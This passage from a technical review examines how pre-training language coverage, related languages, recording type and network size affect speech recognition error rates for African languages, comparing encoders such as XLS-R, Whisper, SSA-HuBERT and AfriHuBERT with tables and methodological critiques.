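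Radford and colleagues also trained a medium-sized model on different fractions of the data, keeping the languages, spelling and test recordings the same. Training on 54,486 hours instead of 3,405 cut the average multilingual WER from 92.4% to 36.4%, but the next 12.5-fold increase only lowered it to 29.2%. More data clearly reduces errors, but the size of the benefit is harder to predict. Because the hours grew in every language at once, the test does not isolate the effect of any one language's share.

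### Seen and unseen languages

Rouditchenko and colleagues also fine-tuned XLS-R and Whisper on FLEURS, one language at a time. They chose 18 languages that both models had in their pre-training data and 13 that neither had. Ten of the 13 are sub-Saharan, and the other three are Asturian, Sorani Kurdish and Kabuverdianu, the Portuguese-based creole of Cape Verde. The table gives the average CER in percent.

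| Languages | XLS-R, 317 million parameters | Whisper-Medium, 769 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 18 seen | 9.3 | 7.7 |
| 13 unseen | 10.5 | 12.6 |
| – 10 sub-Saharan | 11.9 | 14.5 |
| – 3 Indo-European | 5.9 | 6.3 |

On average, both models did worse on unseen languages, and Whisper's accuracy fell far more than XLS-R's. But error rates on the three unseen Indo-European languages were lower than the average for seen languages. One reason is that the seen group includes Japanese and Mandarin, on which XLS-R's CER was over 20%. Another may be that Asturian and Kabuverdianu resemble Spanish and Portuguese.

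XLS-R had no pre-training speech in any of the ten sub-Saharan languages, yet its CER ranged from 6.0% in Luo to 18.1% in Umbundu. Something other than each language's own pre-training hours must explain this threefold difference.

Rouditchenko and colleagues think that the hours of training speech from a language's family affect accuracy. XLS-R, trained on far more Atlantic-Congo speech than Whisper, beat the larger Whisper-Medium in all eight unseen languages of that family. The size of its lead is consistent with closer relatives helping more. Most of XLS-R's Atlantic-Congo speech is Kinyarwanda, a Bantu language, and its CER was 22% to 41% lower than Whisper-Medium's in four of the five Bantu languages, though only 7% lower in Umbundu. XLS-R's training data also included Yoruba, and its CER was 36% lower in Igbo, a fairly close relative. In Fula and Wolof, which have no close relative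 in XLS-R's data, the two models' CERs were nearly equal.

Luo fits the pattern less well, because neither XLS-R nor Whisper was trained on Nilo-Saharan speech, yet both had some of their lowest error rates on Luo. Rouditchenko and colleagues explain XLS-R's small lead there by saying that Nilo-Saharan languages resemble Atlantic-Congo ones, but this does not explain why Whisper also did well. The Afro-Asiatic comparison is weak too, because over 9,000 of XLS-R's roughly 10,000 hours in that family are Maltese, which is only distantly related to Oromo.

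For the seen languages, the team used a better design, dividing XLS-R's CER by Whisper's in each language and comparing this ratio with the ratio of the two models' training hours. Both models were tested on the same sentences, spelling and speakers, so much of what makes a language hard cancels out. The logarithms of the two ratios had a medium-to-strong correlation. According to the fitted line, XLS-R should beat Whisper-Medium where it has at least 9.2 times the hours. It had 17 times the hours in Swahili and 21 times in Afrikaans, the only sub-Saharan languages in the group, but Whisper-Medium was slightly ahead in both. The two models' hours are also not directly comparable, since only Whisper's come with transcripts.

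Fine-tuning considerably reduces the effect of pre-training hours on error. Whisper-Medium's CER in Swahili was 37.7% as released, 13 times its rate in English. After fine-tuning on several hours of FLEURS, it was 4.7%, less than twice the English rate. Radford and colleagues found a steep relationship between pre-training hours and error in released models, which overstates how much those hours matter to a developer who has transcribed speech for fine-tuning.

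### Measuring the distance between languages

"Similar" needs a number before anyone can correlate it with error. The usual source is URIEL, a database that combines several linguistic catalogues and represents each language as a list of features. Researchers compare two lists, $x$ and $y$, by cosine distance:

$$d(x, y) = 1 - \frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert y \rVert}$$

Suppose one language has 30 sounds, another has 25, and they share 20. If each language is a vector with a 1 for each sound it has and a 0 for each it lacks, the cosine distance between them is $1 - 20/\sqrt{30 \times 25}$, or about 0.27. This distance does not depend on how often each sound occurs, so a labial-velar stop that appears in a few expressive words counts as much as one that appears in every sentence.

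Wu, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Lingual Transfer for Speech Processing Using Acoustic Language Similarity*, proposed an alternative that uses recordings. They trained a network to identify which of 195 languages a recording is in, averaged the network's internal vectors for each language, and took the cosine distance between the averages. To compare the measures, they trained one recogniser on Javanese and another on Sundanese, and tested both on other languages without further training. The table gives the rank correlation between distance and CER. A value near 1 means the measure orders the languages almost exactly by error.

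| Measure | What it compares | Javanese, 10 languages | Javanese, 7 languages | Sundanese, 10 languages | Sundanese, 7 languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Position in a family tree | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Geographic | Distance on the map | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.72 |
| Acoustic | Vectors from recordings | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| Syntactic | Grammar | −0.70 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
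| Inventory | Which sounds exist | −0.25 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| Phonological | Sound patterns | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.08 | 0.31 |

Measures based on language family, geography and recordings predicted errors fairly well. Measures of sounds predicted almost nothing, although one might expect them to matter most for speech. Wu and colleagues got the best results by averaging an acoustic and a linguistic measure (0.50 to 0.93), but they picked the linguistic measure that had worked best for each source language, which makes the combination look better than it would on new languages.

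The samples are also very small. With seven languages, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant. The seven include the source language itself, whose distance of zero makes every measure look better. Javanese and Sundanese are spoken in neighbouring parts of the same island, and only one of the target languages, Vunjo in Tanzania, is African.

San, Paraskevopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting positive transfer for improved low-resource speech recognition using acoustic pseudo-tokens*, built a measure of language similarity from XLS-R, the model they planned to adapt. They ran recordings through it, sorted the vectors from a middle layer into clusters, and merged clusters that often follow one another into longer units, which roughly correspond to short stretches of speech. Two languages count as similar if they use these units with similar frequencies.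 The method needs only recordings in both languages, not transcripts or linguistic descriptions.

The team compared this measure with others by adding speech from one of eight Indian languages when adapting XLS-R to Punjabi. The measure's correlation with the improvement was 0.89, against 0.83 for all the database's features combined, 0.48 for the family tree and −0.31 for sound patterns. It also identified the better of two helper languages for Setswana. The correlations use 24 training runs but only eight languages, so the gap between 0.89 and 0.83 means little.

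San and colleagues' criticism of the database matters more for African languages. The database had identical sound-pattern entries for Punjabi and Marathi, probably because a program had filled gaps with estimated values. Poorly described languages have the most gaps. The family tree was also misleading because it placed Hindi no closer to Punjabi than Bengali was, although Hindi helped most and Bengali did not help at all. San and colleagues suggest that long contact between speakers may create useful similarity.

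Language distance is also a poor guide to which translations will help a speech recogniser. *Anchoring Speech with Semantics* (2026) describes a recogniser for Taiwanese Hokkien and Hakka that uses translations of what the speaker says. French translations helped more than English ones, although the database puts French farther from both languages in grammar and sound patterns.

### Regressions with many features

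*Understanding Multilingual ASR Systems* (Gonzalez, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) relates the errors of Whisper and SeamlessM4T on FLEURS in 40 languages to 168 features from the World Atlas. The team used random forests, which combine many decision trees and rank each feature by how much it improves the prediction. For Whisper, half of the features about sounds and half of those about meaning ranked in the top group, compared with 37% of those about word structure and 28% of those about sentence structure. The team concludes that Whisper depends more on the form of words and SeamlessM4T more on grammar.

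The study's design cannot support many of these conclusions. With four times as many features as languages, some features will correlate with the errors by chance. The significance tests compared models with and without language family, so a significant result is evidence that family matters, not that the feature does. Most importantly, the analysis has no term for training hours. Indo-European languages share many features and also have most of the hours, so a feature common among them could seem to make speech easier to recognise. Afrikaans was the only sub-Saharan language in the analysis.

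*The Limits of Data Scaling* (Liang, Ballier and colleagues, 2025) compared training hours with the range of sub-tokens Whisper considers, rather than with error. Sub-tokens are the pieces of words Whisper uses to write text, drawn from a fixed list of about 50,000. For two hours of speech in each of 49 languages, the team counted how many different sub-tokens appeared among the decoder's 50 most likely candidates across all steps. The count's correlation with training hours was weak and not significant (0.178), while the writing system explained 63% of the count's variation. The count averaged about 22,900 for languages in Latin script and about 10,400 for those in Arabic script.

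Liang and colleagues infer that languages with few training hours have a comparably broad range of candidates. But a broad range is not necessarily good, because a decoder may list more alternatives when its confidence in a word is low. They also left out the 16 languages with a CER of 30% or more, including Amharic, which Whisper wrote in Latin letters. This removed many of the languages where a shortage of data would have shown.

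Two studies compare speakers of the same language, which avoids differences in spelling between languages. *Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) reports that, in every recogniser tested, errors on English speech rose with the distance between English and the speaker's first language. Accents from distant languages may also be rarer in the training data, so the result could reflect linguistic distance or a shortage of training speech. *A study on the impact of region specific data* (2026) found that WER in several Indian languages rose with distance from the region where the training speech came from. For Whisper, the correlation was 0.73 in Maithili and 0.57 in Hindi, though each figure is based on few districts. Similarly, training speech recorded in one region may improve accuracy less for Fula or Hausa speakers elsewhere.

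### Why the causes are hard to separate

Languages with many hours of training speech tend to have other advantages, including clean recordings, standardized spelling and related languages that are also well represented in the training data. Suppose, for illustration, that sixteen times the hours cuts errors by 30%, and that better recordings and spelling cut the remaining errors by 29%. Errors then fall to 0.70 × 0.71, or about half, which matches the halving that Radford and colleagues found for each sixteenfold increase in hours. A researcher who plotted only hours and errors would attribute the whole reduction to hours.

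The type of recording a model trains on can matter more than whether it trained on related languages. When Rouditchenko and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 12 unseen languages from Common Voice, XLS-R was more accurate than Whisper-Medium in ten, including the Indo-European languages Kurdish, Odia and Sardinian, although Whisper had trained on more Indo-European speech. XLS-R had trained on Common Voice recordings in other languages and Whisper had not, which the team thinks probably helped XLS-R. *Language Complexity and Speech Recognition Accuracy* reports that models also learned complex writing systems more slowly and less stably.

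A regression could include all these factors, but it can only separate their effects if some languages break the usual pattern, for example by having many hours of training speech but few well-covered relatives. Kinyarwanda, the sub-Saharan language with by far the most hours in XLS-R's data, would be the best African case, but FLEURS does not include it. The sub-Saharan languages in both FLEURS and XLS-R's data have between 3 and 91 hours, so these comparisons cannot show how a thousand hours of pre-training speech would affect error for an African language.

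## Experiments that change the pre-training languages

None of the encoders in these correlations had thousands of hours of pre-training speech in any of the African languages that FLEURS tests. Several research groups have pre-trained encoders that do, and compared them with encoders pre-trained on other mixes of languages after fine-tuning them all on the same transcripts. If only the languages differed, they would explain any difference in error, but usually the total hours, the size of the network or the type of recording differed as well.

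### Starting from high-resource speech

In *Large vocabulary speech recognition for languages of Africa*, Ritchie, Cheng and colleagues at Google (2022) tested whether adding high-resource languages to pre-training helps an encoder that is also pre-trained on African speech. They used the wav2vec 2.0 method to pre-train a network of 600 million parameters on about 17,400 hours of untranscribed audio in African languages, mostly from YouTube. They pre-trained a second copy first on 900,000 hours of YouTube audio in high-resource languages and then on the same African audio. They fine-tuned both on transcribed speech in 15 African languages. The table gives the average WER, in percent, for groups of languages with different amounts of untranscribed speech.

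| Languages | Untranscribed hours | WER, African speech only | WER, high-resource speech first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa, Yoruba, Akan, Igbo | 16,970 | 50.1 | 49.3 |
| Kinyarwanda, Southern Sotho, Swahili, Xhosa, Zulu | 450, plus short voice searches | 9.6 | 8.4 |
| Ndebele, Northern Sotho, Swati, Tswana, Tsonga, Venda | none | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| All 15 | 17,400 | 19.1 | 18.2 |

Adding about 50 times as much speech cut the average error by less than one percentage point. Errors fell in 11 languages, although the paper's text gives the number as seven. Xhosa improved most, from 11.1% to 7.1%. The four West African languages that made up almost all the hours of untranscribed speech had the smallest relative improvements. Speech from high-resource languages may therefore partly make up for a lack of speech in a given language.

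Poor transcripts could also explain why the West African languages gained so little. Their transcribed speech came from people describing pictures, and Ritchie and colleagues found one-word recordings and mismatches between audio and text, which a better encoder cannot repair. The South African test recordings came from the same collections as the fine-tuning data, so the 1.4% error in Tswana is probably a poor guide to accuracy on other Tswana speech. The team also did not train a version of the model on high-resource speech alone, so the experiment does not show how much the African speech contributed.

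An earlier and much smaller study did compare African with non-African speech directly. In *Using Radio Archives for Low-Resource Speech Recognition*, Doumbouya, Einstein and Piech (2021) trained wav2vec, the predecessor of wav2vec 2.0, on 142 hours of Guinean radio in French and local languages such as Maninka, Pular and Susu. They compared the result with the same network trained on 960 hours of English audiobooks. They trained a small classifier on each encoder's output to recognise 105 short phrases, such as digits, names and "add a contact".

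The two encoders were about equally accurate, at 88.0% for the radio version and 88.8% for the English one. Doumbouya and colleagues suggest that closeness to the target languages made up for the radio data being smaller and noisier. Pre-training on English speech clearly helped too, because a classifier that used standard acoustic measurements instead of an encoder reached only 74.1%. Choosing among 105 phrases is much easier than transcribing free speech, so this test may not show small differences between the encoders.

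### Training only on African speech

Caubrière and Gauthier trained the encoder they released in 2024 on broadcast news collected from public websites in several African countries during May 2023. The recordings include studio speech and noisy street interviews. After software removed the parts without speech, nearly 60,000 hours remained in 21 languages and variants. Swahili has 14,632 hours, Hausa 9,211, Kinyarwanda 8,046 and African-accented French 5,670, while Wolof has 64 and Mossi 13. Training only on African speech changed which languages dominate, but the hours were still distributed very unevenly across languages.

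The encoder, SSA-HuBERT (for sub-Saharan Africa), has 90 million parameters. After fine-tuning on FLEURS, it had an average CER of 13.8%. Caubrière and Gauthier compare this with 13.6% for a FLEURS baseline that has over six times as many parameters and was pre-trained on seven times as much speech. This is good evidence that a small encoder with the right data can come close to a large one, but it is not good evidence that African speech is better for pre-training, because the two encoders also differ in size, hours of speech, languages and training method.

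The fine-tuning method also affected CER more than the choice between the two encoders did. When the researchers fine-tuned SSA-HuBERT on each language separately, the average CER was 15.8%. Fine-tuning first on all 20 languages together, then on each one, lowered it to 13.8%. The baseline figure is uncertain too, because Conneau and colleagues' own FLEURS paper gives 15.6% for the region, which would put SSA-HuBERT's 13.8% ahead.

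SSA-HuBERT's CER averaged 11.2% on the five FLEURS languages in its pre-training data and 14.6% on the other 15. The gap looks like an effect of coverage, but the groups contain different languages, some of which may be harder to transcribe or have worse transcripts. Wolof and Fula, which were in the pre-training data, had CERs of 17.0% and 17.8%, while Luo, which was not, had 8.2%.

Comparing two encoders on the same language is a better test. Caubrière and Gauthier (2025), in *Scaling HuBERT for African Languages*, trained larger encoders on their African broadcasts. They compared one of these, SSA-HuBERT-Large, with an XLS-R model of the same size (317 million parameters) and fine-tuned both on FLEURS in the same way. The next table gives average word error rates in percent, grouped by which encoder was pre-trained on speech in the language.

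| Languages | Number | SSA-HuBERT-Large | XLS-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen by SSA-HuBERT | 5 | 28.3 | 32.9 |
| Unseen by SSA-HuBERT | 15 | 41.0 | 41.3 |
| – Afrikaans | 1 | 42.3 | 27.9 |
| – six others that XLS-R had seen | 6 | 40.9 | 42.1 |
| – eight that neither had seen | 8 | 40.9 | 42.4 |
| All | 20 | 37.8 | 39.2 |

SSA-HuBERT-Large led by 4.6 points on the languages in its pre-training data and by 0.3 on the others. Without Afrikaans, its lead on the others was 1.4 points. This 1.4-point lead roughly indicates the effect of other differences between the encoders, such as the training method and the recordings. If those differences affect all languages equally, about three of the 4.6 points come from including the languages in pre-training. The estimate is crude because it rests on five included languages.

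The seen languages had very different amounts of pre-training speech, which allows a further check.

| Language | Hours, SSA-HuBERT | Hours, XLS-R | WER, SSA-HuBERT-Large | WER, XLS-R | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 14,632 | 91 | 12.0 | 19.4 | 38% |
| Hausa | 9,211 | 75 | 21.6 | 30.0 | 28% |
| Fula | 1,875 | 0 | 50.9 | 54.2 | 6% |
| Lingala | 1,269 | 72 | 14.9 | 16.9 | 12% |
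| Wolof | 64 | 0 | 42.2 | 44.1 | 4% |

Swahili and Hausa, which had by far the most hours, improved most, and Wolof improved about as much as a typical unseen language. Fula's error fell only slightly for its 1,875 hours, possibly because those hours cover several varieties that may differ from the one in FLEURS. These comparisons are the strongest evidence so far that coverage lowers error in African languages, because each uses the same sentences, speakers and spelling. They also suggest that the effect becomes large only with thousands of hours.

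After fine-tuning on several hours of transcribed speech, it seems to matter little whether an encoder was pre-trained on 50 hours of a language or none. XLS-R was pre-trained on between 3 and 82 hours each of Amharic, Ganda, Shona, Somali, Yoruba and Zulu, while SSA-HuBERT's pre-training data had no speech labelled as any of these languages. SSA-HuBERT-Large still led in them by 1.2 points, almost the same margin as in the eight languages that neither encoder was pre-trained on.

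Afrikaans is the exception, with XLS-R more than 14 points ahead. The likely reason is that Afrikaans descends from Dutch, and a third of XLS-R's speech was in other Germanic languages. Babu and colleagues list some 145,000 hours of these, including 20,070 of Dutch. The only Indo-European language listed for SSA-HuBERT is French. XLS-R's 87 hours of Afrikaans are a less likely reason, because it had similar amounts of Somali (82 hours) and Yoruba (75 hours) and did about as well as SSA-HuBERT-Large on both. Even the largest SSA-HuBERT, three times the size of XLS-R, had a WER of 39.8% in Afrikaans.

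The Afrikaans result supports the claim that transfer works better between similar languages, but it covers only one language, and few other African languages have relatives with so many hours of recorded speech. FLEURS also has few Afrikaans recordings, which may make the Afrikaans score depend more on pre-training.

Leaving a sound out of pre-training seems to hurt accuracy less than leaving out related languages. Taguchi, Le Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained self-supervised speech models can recognize unseen consonants*, fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT models on Glui and West !Xoon, two Khoisan languages with many clicks. The models consistently recognised clicks more accurately than other sounds. Clicks are short and acoustically distinctive, so the result may not extend to subtler sounds such as implosives. It is still good evidence that models can learn sounds that were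 rare or absent in pre-training, at least when they are fine-tuned on some transcribed speech.

### Extending an existing encoder

Training an encoder from scratch makes no use of what an earlier encoder has learned. Continued pre-training instead trains a released encoder further on untranscribed speech in new languages. Alabi and colleagues compared the two approaches when they built AfriHuBERT from mHuBERT-147 and 10,000 hours of mostly African speech.

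They trained three versions. Two continued from mHuBERT-147, one predicting its original sound clusters and the other predicting new clusters computed from African speech. The third started from scratch and predicted the new clusters. They then fine-tuned these and six other encoders on the same data, three hours per language from 25 languages. The table gives the average word error rate on the 21 African languages, which are the FLEURS group plus Kinyarwanda.

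| Encoder | Parameters (millions) | Pre-training hours | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA-HuBERT | 95 | 60,000 | 56.2 |
| AfriHuBERT, from scratch | 95 | 10,000 | 52.9 |
| mHuBERT-147 | 95 | 90,000 | 52.1 |
| AfriHuBERT, continued with old clusters | 95 | 90,000 + 10,000 | 49.3 |
| AfriHuBERT, continued with new clusters | 95 | 90,000 + 10,000 | 48.7 |
| XEUS | 577 | 1.08 million | 49.5 |
| XLS-R | 317 | 436,000 | 49.4 |
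| MMS | 317 | 491,000 | 48.0 |
| w2v-BERT 2.0 | 580 | 4.5 million | 39.3 |

Continued pre-training lowered the average error from 52.1% to 48.7%, making AfriHuBERT about as accurate as encoders more than three times its size. Accuracy improved for all the African languages, including Luo, which was absent from mHuBERT-147's training data and had only a few hours of religious recordings in the new data. Accuracy fell for Arabic, English, French and Portuguese, which had dominated the original training data but made up little of the new data.

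Recomputing the clusters changed the result by only 0.6 points. If a shortage of African speech harmed HuBERT-style encoders mainly by leaving rare sounds without their own clusters, the new clusters should have helped more. The comparison is not decisive, because the new clusters were computed from mHuBERT-147's vectors, which may already have blurred some distinctions between sounds.

The version trained from scratch came within a point of mHuBERT-147 with a ninth of the hours of speech. Its labels came from mHuBERT-147's vectors, which carried over some knowledge from the older data, so it is not a purely African encoder. Alabi and colleagues stopped training all three versions after 100,000 updates and suspect that the one trained from scratch needed longer.

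SSA-HuBERT did worst on average, although it beat mHuBERT-147 in Hausa and Swahili, two of its largest training languages. Caubrière and Gauthier found the same pattern in their 2025 experiments. Their retrained 95-million-parameter encoder had a higher average WER than AfriHuBERT (45.1% against 40.6%) but did better in Hausa, Swahili and Fula. The encoder trained on a lot of speech from a few African languages thus did better in those languages, while AfriHuBERT, which was built on a multilingual base and trained on less speech from each of many languages, did better in the other 17.

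The fine-tuning recipe can reverse a ranking here too. AfriHuBERT was 0.7 points ahead of XLS-R in Alabi and colleagues' tests but 1.4 points behind it in those of Caubrière and Gauthier, who fine-tuned on all the FLEURS training speech for the region and then on each language separately. XLS-R's error was about ten points lower with Caubrière and Gauthier's recipe, which is more than most of the gaps between encoders.

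An English encoder trained further on an African language can also beat one pre-trained on African languages. In *Speech Language Models for Under-Represented Languages*, Sy, Doucouré and colleagues (2025) took the original HuBERT, which had learned from 960 hours of English audiobooks, and trained it further on 860 hours of mostly spontaneous Wolof speech from the web. They then fine-tuned each encoder on 98 hours of transcribed Wolof. The word error rate was 35.7% for the extended model, 39.5% for the English HuBERT and 41.1% for SSA-HuBERT, the African encoder.

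Surprisingly, a model pre-trained on 960 hours of English did slightly better on Wolof than SSA-HuBERT, which was pre-trained on 60,000 hours of mostly African speech. Sy and colleagues think SSA-HuBERT probably trained for too few passes through its data, and note that only 0.1% of that data was Wolof. They attribute their own model's lead to continued pre-training and better Wolof recordings, but they did not test the two separately. They also split four of the five test collections at random, so some speakers may appear in both the training and test data. That probably affects the absolute scores more than the models' ranking.

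In similar work on South African languages, Lam-Yee-Mui, Ondel Yang and Klejch (*Comparing Self-Supervised Pre-Training and Semi-Supervised Training*, 2023) continued pre-training XLSR-53, XLS-R's predecessor, on untranscribed speech. Their setting had 200 hours of untranscribed speech and 10 hours of transcribed speech. Vaessen, Ordelman and van Leeuwen (*Self-supervised learning of speech representations with Dutch archival data*, 2025) later summarized this work, writing that the South African speech came from television soap operas and that training on it improved recognition.

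Better pre-training should matter most where transcripts are scarcest, and the results of Alabi and colleagues are consistent with this. With ten minutes of transcribed speech per language, AfriHuBERT had a word error rate of 65.7%, compared with 73.0% for mHuBERT-147. This 7.3-point gap is about twice the gap with three hours. With 30 minutes, error rates fell considerably for every encoder but stayed above 60% in most languages. Even with continued pre-training, the transcripts produced after ten minutes of training speech were far too poor to use.

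The advantage also held when the team tested the fine-tuned models on Common Voice in eight African languages without further training. AfriHuBERT's average WER was 63.6%, compared with 65.2% for MMS and 68.8% for mHuBERT-147. All three models did much worse than they had on FLEURS. AfriHuBERT's pre-training data includes 1,606 hours of Common Voice, so exposure to this type of recording may explain part of its lead.

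### Adding speech from a related language

Some languages lack even 100 hours of untranscribed speech. San and colleagues tested whether speech from a better-recorded "donor" language can make up for the shortage. They continued XLS-R's pre-training on ten hours of the target language plus about 60 hours of a donor, then fine-tuned the model on one hour of transcribed speech. The main target was Punjabi, with eight donors. A smaller test used Setswana, a Bantu language of southern Africa, with two donors. The table gives word error rates in percent.

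| Untranscribed speech added to XLS-R | Punjabi | Setswana |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | 20.8 |
| 10 hours of the target | 25.0 | 12.6 |
| 10 hours of the target and a less similar donor | 25.2 (Bengali) | 12.0 (Northern Sotho) |
| 10 hours of the target and the most similar donor | 23.5 (Hindi) | 11.6 (Sesotho) |
| 70 hours of the target | 22.2 | – |

Adding Hindi closed just over half of the gap in error between 10 and 70 hours of Punjabi. Urdu and Gujarati each lowered the error to 24.4% and Marathi to 24.6%, while Odia, Tamil and Malayalam helped as little as Bengali. Results for each combination varied by only a few tenths of a point across three runs with different donor recordings, so the choice of recordings does not explain the ranking.

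For Setswana, the first ten hours of its own speech cut the WER by 8.2 points, and 56 hours of Sesotho cut it by only one more. Part of the larger gain probably comes from the type of recording. All the Setswana speech is from NCHLT, a corpus that was not in XLS-R's pre-training data, so the encoder learned about the microphones and reading style from those ten hours as well as the language. The result for Galician, another target language, supports this explanation. Its recordings came from Common Voice, which was already in XLS-R's pre-training data, and ten more hours improved the WER by only 0.4 points.

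The team's measure of similarity predicted the best donor. It is the cosine similarity between the frequencies of acoustic tokens in two languages. These tokens are the units that San and colleagues derived from XLS-R's vectors. If three tokens make up 50%, 30% and 20% of one language and 40%, 40% and 20% of another, the similarity is 0.97. Sesotho's similarity to Setswana was 0.96, and Northern Sotho's was 0.88.

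The tokens correspond loosely to speech sounds. The most frequent one in Punjabi matched the vowel "a" 69% of the time, and in Hindi it matched a long "a". The tokens come from the encoder that the researchers are about to adapt, so the measure compares languages as that encoder represents them, which a database of linguistic features cannot do.

The evidence that the measure works for African languages is weak. Setswana had only two donors, so the measure had an even chance of ranking them correctly by luck. It also chose correctly between two donors for Galician and for Iban, a language of Borneo, but guessing would get all three right one time in eight. The recordings were mostly read speech, and each donor's recordings were similar in type to the target's, so nobody knows how well the measure works when the donor speech comes from radio and the target speech from Bible readings.

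Related languages also help when a model is trained on no speech from the target language. Jacobs and Kamper (2021) studied this with 11 languages of southern Africa in *Multilingual transfer of acoustic word embeddings*. An acoustic word embedding is a vector for a spoken word, designed so that recordings of the same word get similar vectors. This lets people search speech without transcripts. Jacobs and Kamper trained a model on words from several languages and used it on a new language with no further training. They kept the amount of data per language equal, so related languages had no advantage in quantity.

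Training on languages from the target's own family gave large improvements, and adding the first related language gave the biggest single gain. *Multilingual acoustic word embeddings for zero-resource languages* (2024) treats Nguni, which includes Zulu, and Sotho-Tswana as separate families, although both are branches of Bantu. Results for Zulu and Sotho fell step by step as fewer of the training languages were related to them. This design isolates relatedness better than the encoder experiments do, but the models learn from labelled pairs of words, so the effect may differ in size for encoders that learn from untranscribed speech.

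### Recognising which language it is

The largest apparent gains from African pre-training are in language identification, where a system names the language of a recording. SSA-HuBERT identified 90.4% of the FLEURS recordings correctly, compared with 62.2% for the best FLEURS baseline. But SSA-HuBERT had an easier task, because Caubrière and Gauthier fine-tuned it to choose among 20 sub-Saharan languages, while the baseline had to choose among all 102 FLEURS languages. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time with 20 languages and about 1% with 102. The baseline could also mistake Afrikaans for Dutch, which a system limited to African languages cannot do.

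Alabi and colleagues had every encoder choose among the same 25 languages and scored the results with F1, which combines missed and false identifications. SSA-HuBERT averaged 88.0% on the African languages, compared with 85.8% for mHuBERT-147 and 78.2% for XLS-R. African pre-training therefore gave an advantage, but one much smaller than 28 points.

The encoders ranked differently on transcription and language identification. The AfriHuBERT version trained from scratch was the worst of the three at transcription but the best at identification, with 92.0% accuracy against 90.0% for the best transcriber. XEUS, pre-trained on 4,057 languages, scored highest at 95.5%, although its pre-training data also included FLEURS recordings. Wide language coverage seems to help identification more than transcription. Similarly, the radio encoder of Doumbouya and colleagues matched the English encoder at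 recognising phrases but was better at identifying Maninka, Pular and Susu, with 79.1% accuracy against 65.2%. That test had only 84 clips, from the same six radio stations as the training speech, so familiarity with the recordings may account for some of the difference.

The classifier on top of the encoder also affects accuracy. For the 2025 encoders, Caubrière and Gauthier tried a single output layer and then added intermediate layers, which raised the smallest encoder's accuracy from 78.3% to 85.5%. SSA-HuBERT-Large was 3.4 points behind AfriHuBERT with the single layer, but level with it when intermediate layers were added (93.7% and 93.5%).

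AfriHuBERT's main error was labelling about 40% of the Zulu recordings as Xhosa, a closely related language. It did not make the opposite mistake. Alabi and colleagues suggest two explanations, the similarity between the languages and quirks of the training data. Similarity alone would be more likely to cause errors in both directions, so the data probably played a part. For instance, mHuBERT-147 was trained on Xhosa but not Zulu, which was added only in the continued training. The confusion doesn't seem to hurt transcription. In the 2025 tests, AfriHuBERT's word error rate was 36.0% in Zulu and 36.6% in Xhosa, both below its average.

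### Hours, network size and recordings

w2v-BERT 2.0 is the main argument against putting language coverage first. It had an average WER of 39.3% on the African languages in the tests of Alabi and colleagues, almost nine points better than the next encoder. Its 580 million parameters cannot be the whole reason, because XEUS is the same size and got 49.5%. XEUS also has far more languages, 4,057 compared with 143. What w2v-BERT 2.0 does have is four times as many hours, 4.5 million, and a different training method. Because its training data are private, it may also have learned from more Hausa or Swahili than any public collection contains.

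Azunre, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) built *DONDO*, a set of open speech recognisers for 27 language varieties used in Africa, by fine-tuning w2v-BERT 2.0 rather than an encoder trained on African speech.

Comparing MMS with XLS-R comes closer to testing the effect of language coverage alone. Both models use the wav2vec 2.0 method and have 317 million parameters, and their training hours differ by only an eighth, but MMS covers 1,406 languages and XLS-R covers 128. MMS was 1.4 points better on African languages. That is a small gain for 11 times as many languages, but most of the added languages have only about 40 hours of scripture recordings each, and the 2025 results for XLS-R suggest that this much data makes little difference after fine-tuning.

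Network size had a larger effect, at least up to 317 million parameters. With the same 60,000 hours of speech, the SSA-HuBERT encoders had average word error rates of 45.1% with 95 million parameters, 37.8% with 317 million and 37.2% with 964 million. The increase from 95 million to 317 million cut the error by 7.3 points, five times SSA-HuBERT-Large's overall lead over XLS-R. The encoders also differed in how they were trained. The published settings imply that the large encoder processed about two hours of audio per update and the small one 50 minutes, and the larger encoders learned from labels that the small one had helped to produce.

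Whether pre-training works at all can depend on the recordings. Vaessen and colleagues took 960 hours of clean English audiobooks and degraded them in controlled ways before training wav2vec 2.0. After fine-tuning, the encoder trained on the clean version had a WER of 12.4%. Replacing a third of the recordings with noise raised this to 18.5%, and replacing a third with music raised it to 15.4%. Joining recordings of two different speakers gave 16.8%. When they mixed songs with vocals into the speech, training did not converge.

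African radio and web video often contain music, noise and quick changes of speaker. Ritchie and colleagues suspected that background music and distorted sound made their African YouTube audio less useful, and Caubrière and Gauthier removed jingles and songs for the same reason. An encoder trained on African broadcasts may therefore do worse than one trained on European audiobooks because of the recordings rather than the languages.

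Vaessen and colleagues also ran the kind of comparison that is missing for African languages. They trained an encoder on about 56,000 hours of Dutch television speech and compared it with XLSR-53, which has the same design but was trained on 56,000 hours of speech in 53 languages, including Dutch. They fine-tuned both on a corpus of spoken Dutch and tested them on broadcast news. The last row of the table gives results for XLS-R after continued pre-training on the Dutch television speech.

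| Encoder | Pre-training speech | WER on Dutch news |
|---|---|---|
| XLSR-53 | 56,000 hours, 53 languages | 14.3 |
| XLS-R | 436,000 hours, 128 languages | 13.2 |
| Dutch only | 56,000 hours, one language | 11.1 |
| XLS-R, continued on Dutch | 436,000 + 56,000 hours | 9.5 |

With total hours and network size equal, concentrating pre-training on the target language cut the error by about a fifth. Adding Dutch speech to a multilingual encoder reduced it further, which agrees with the results for AfriHuBERT and Wolof. However, the Dutch encoder was pre-trained on television and XLSR-53 mostly on audiobooks, so a test on broadcast news probably favoured the Dutch encoder. On audiobooks, XLSR-53 had a slightly lower error, 13.0% against 13.3%.

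Even this comparison cannot fully separate the effect of language from that of recording type. That would require the same kind of speech in every language, for example by training one encoder on 14,000 hours of Swahili radio and another on 14,000 hours of radio in 50 languages. The broadcasts used to train SSA-HuBERT contain enough Swahili for the first encoder.

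## Experiments that train on a helper language first

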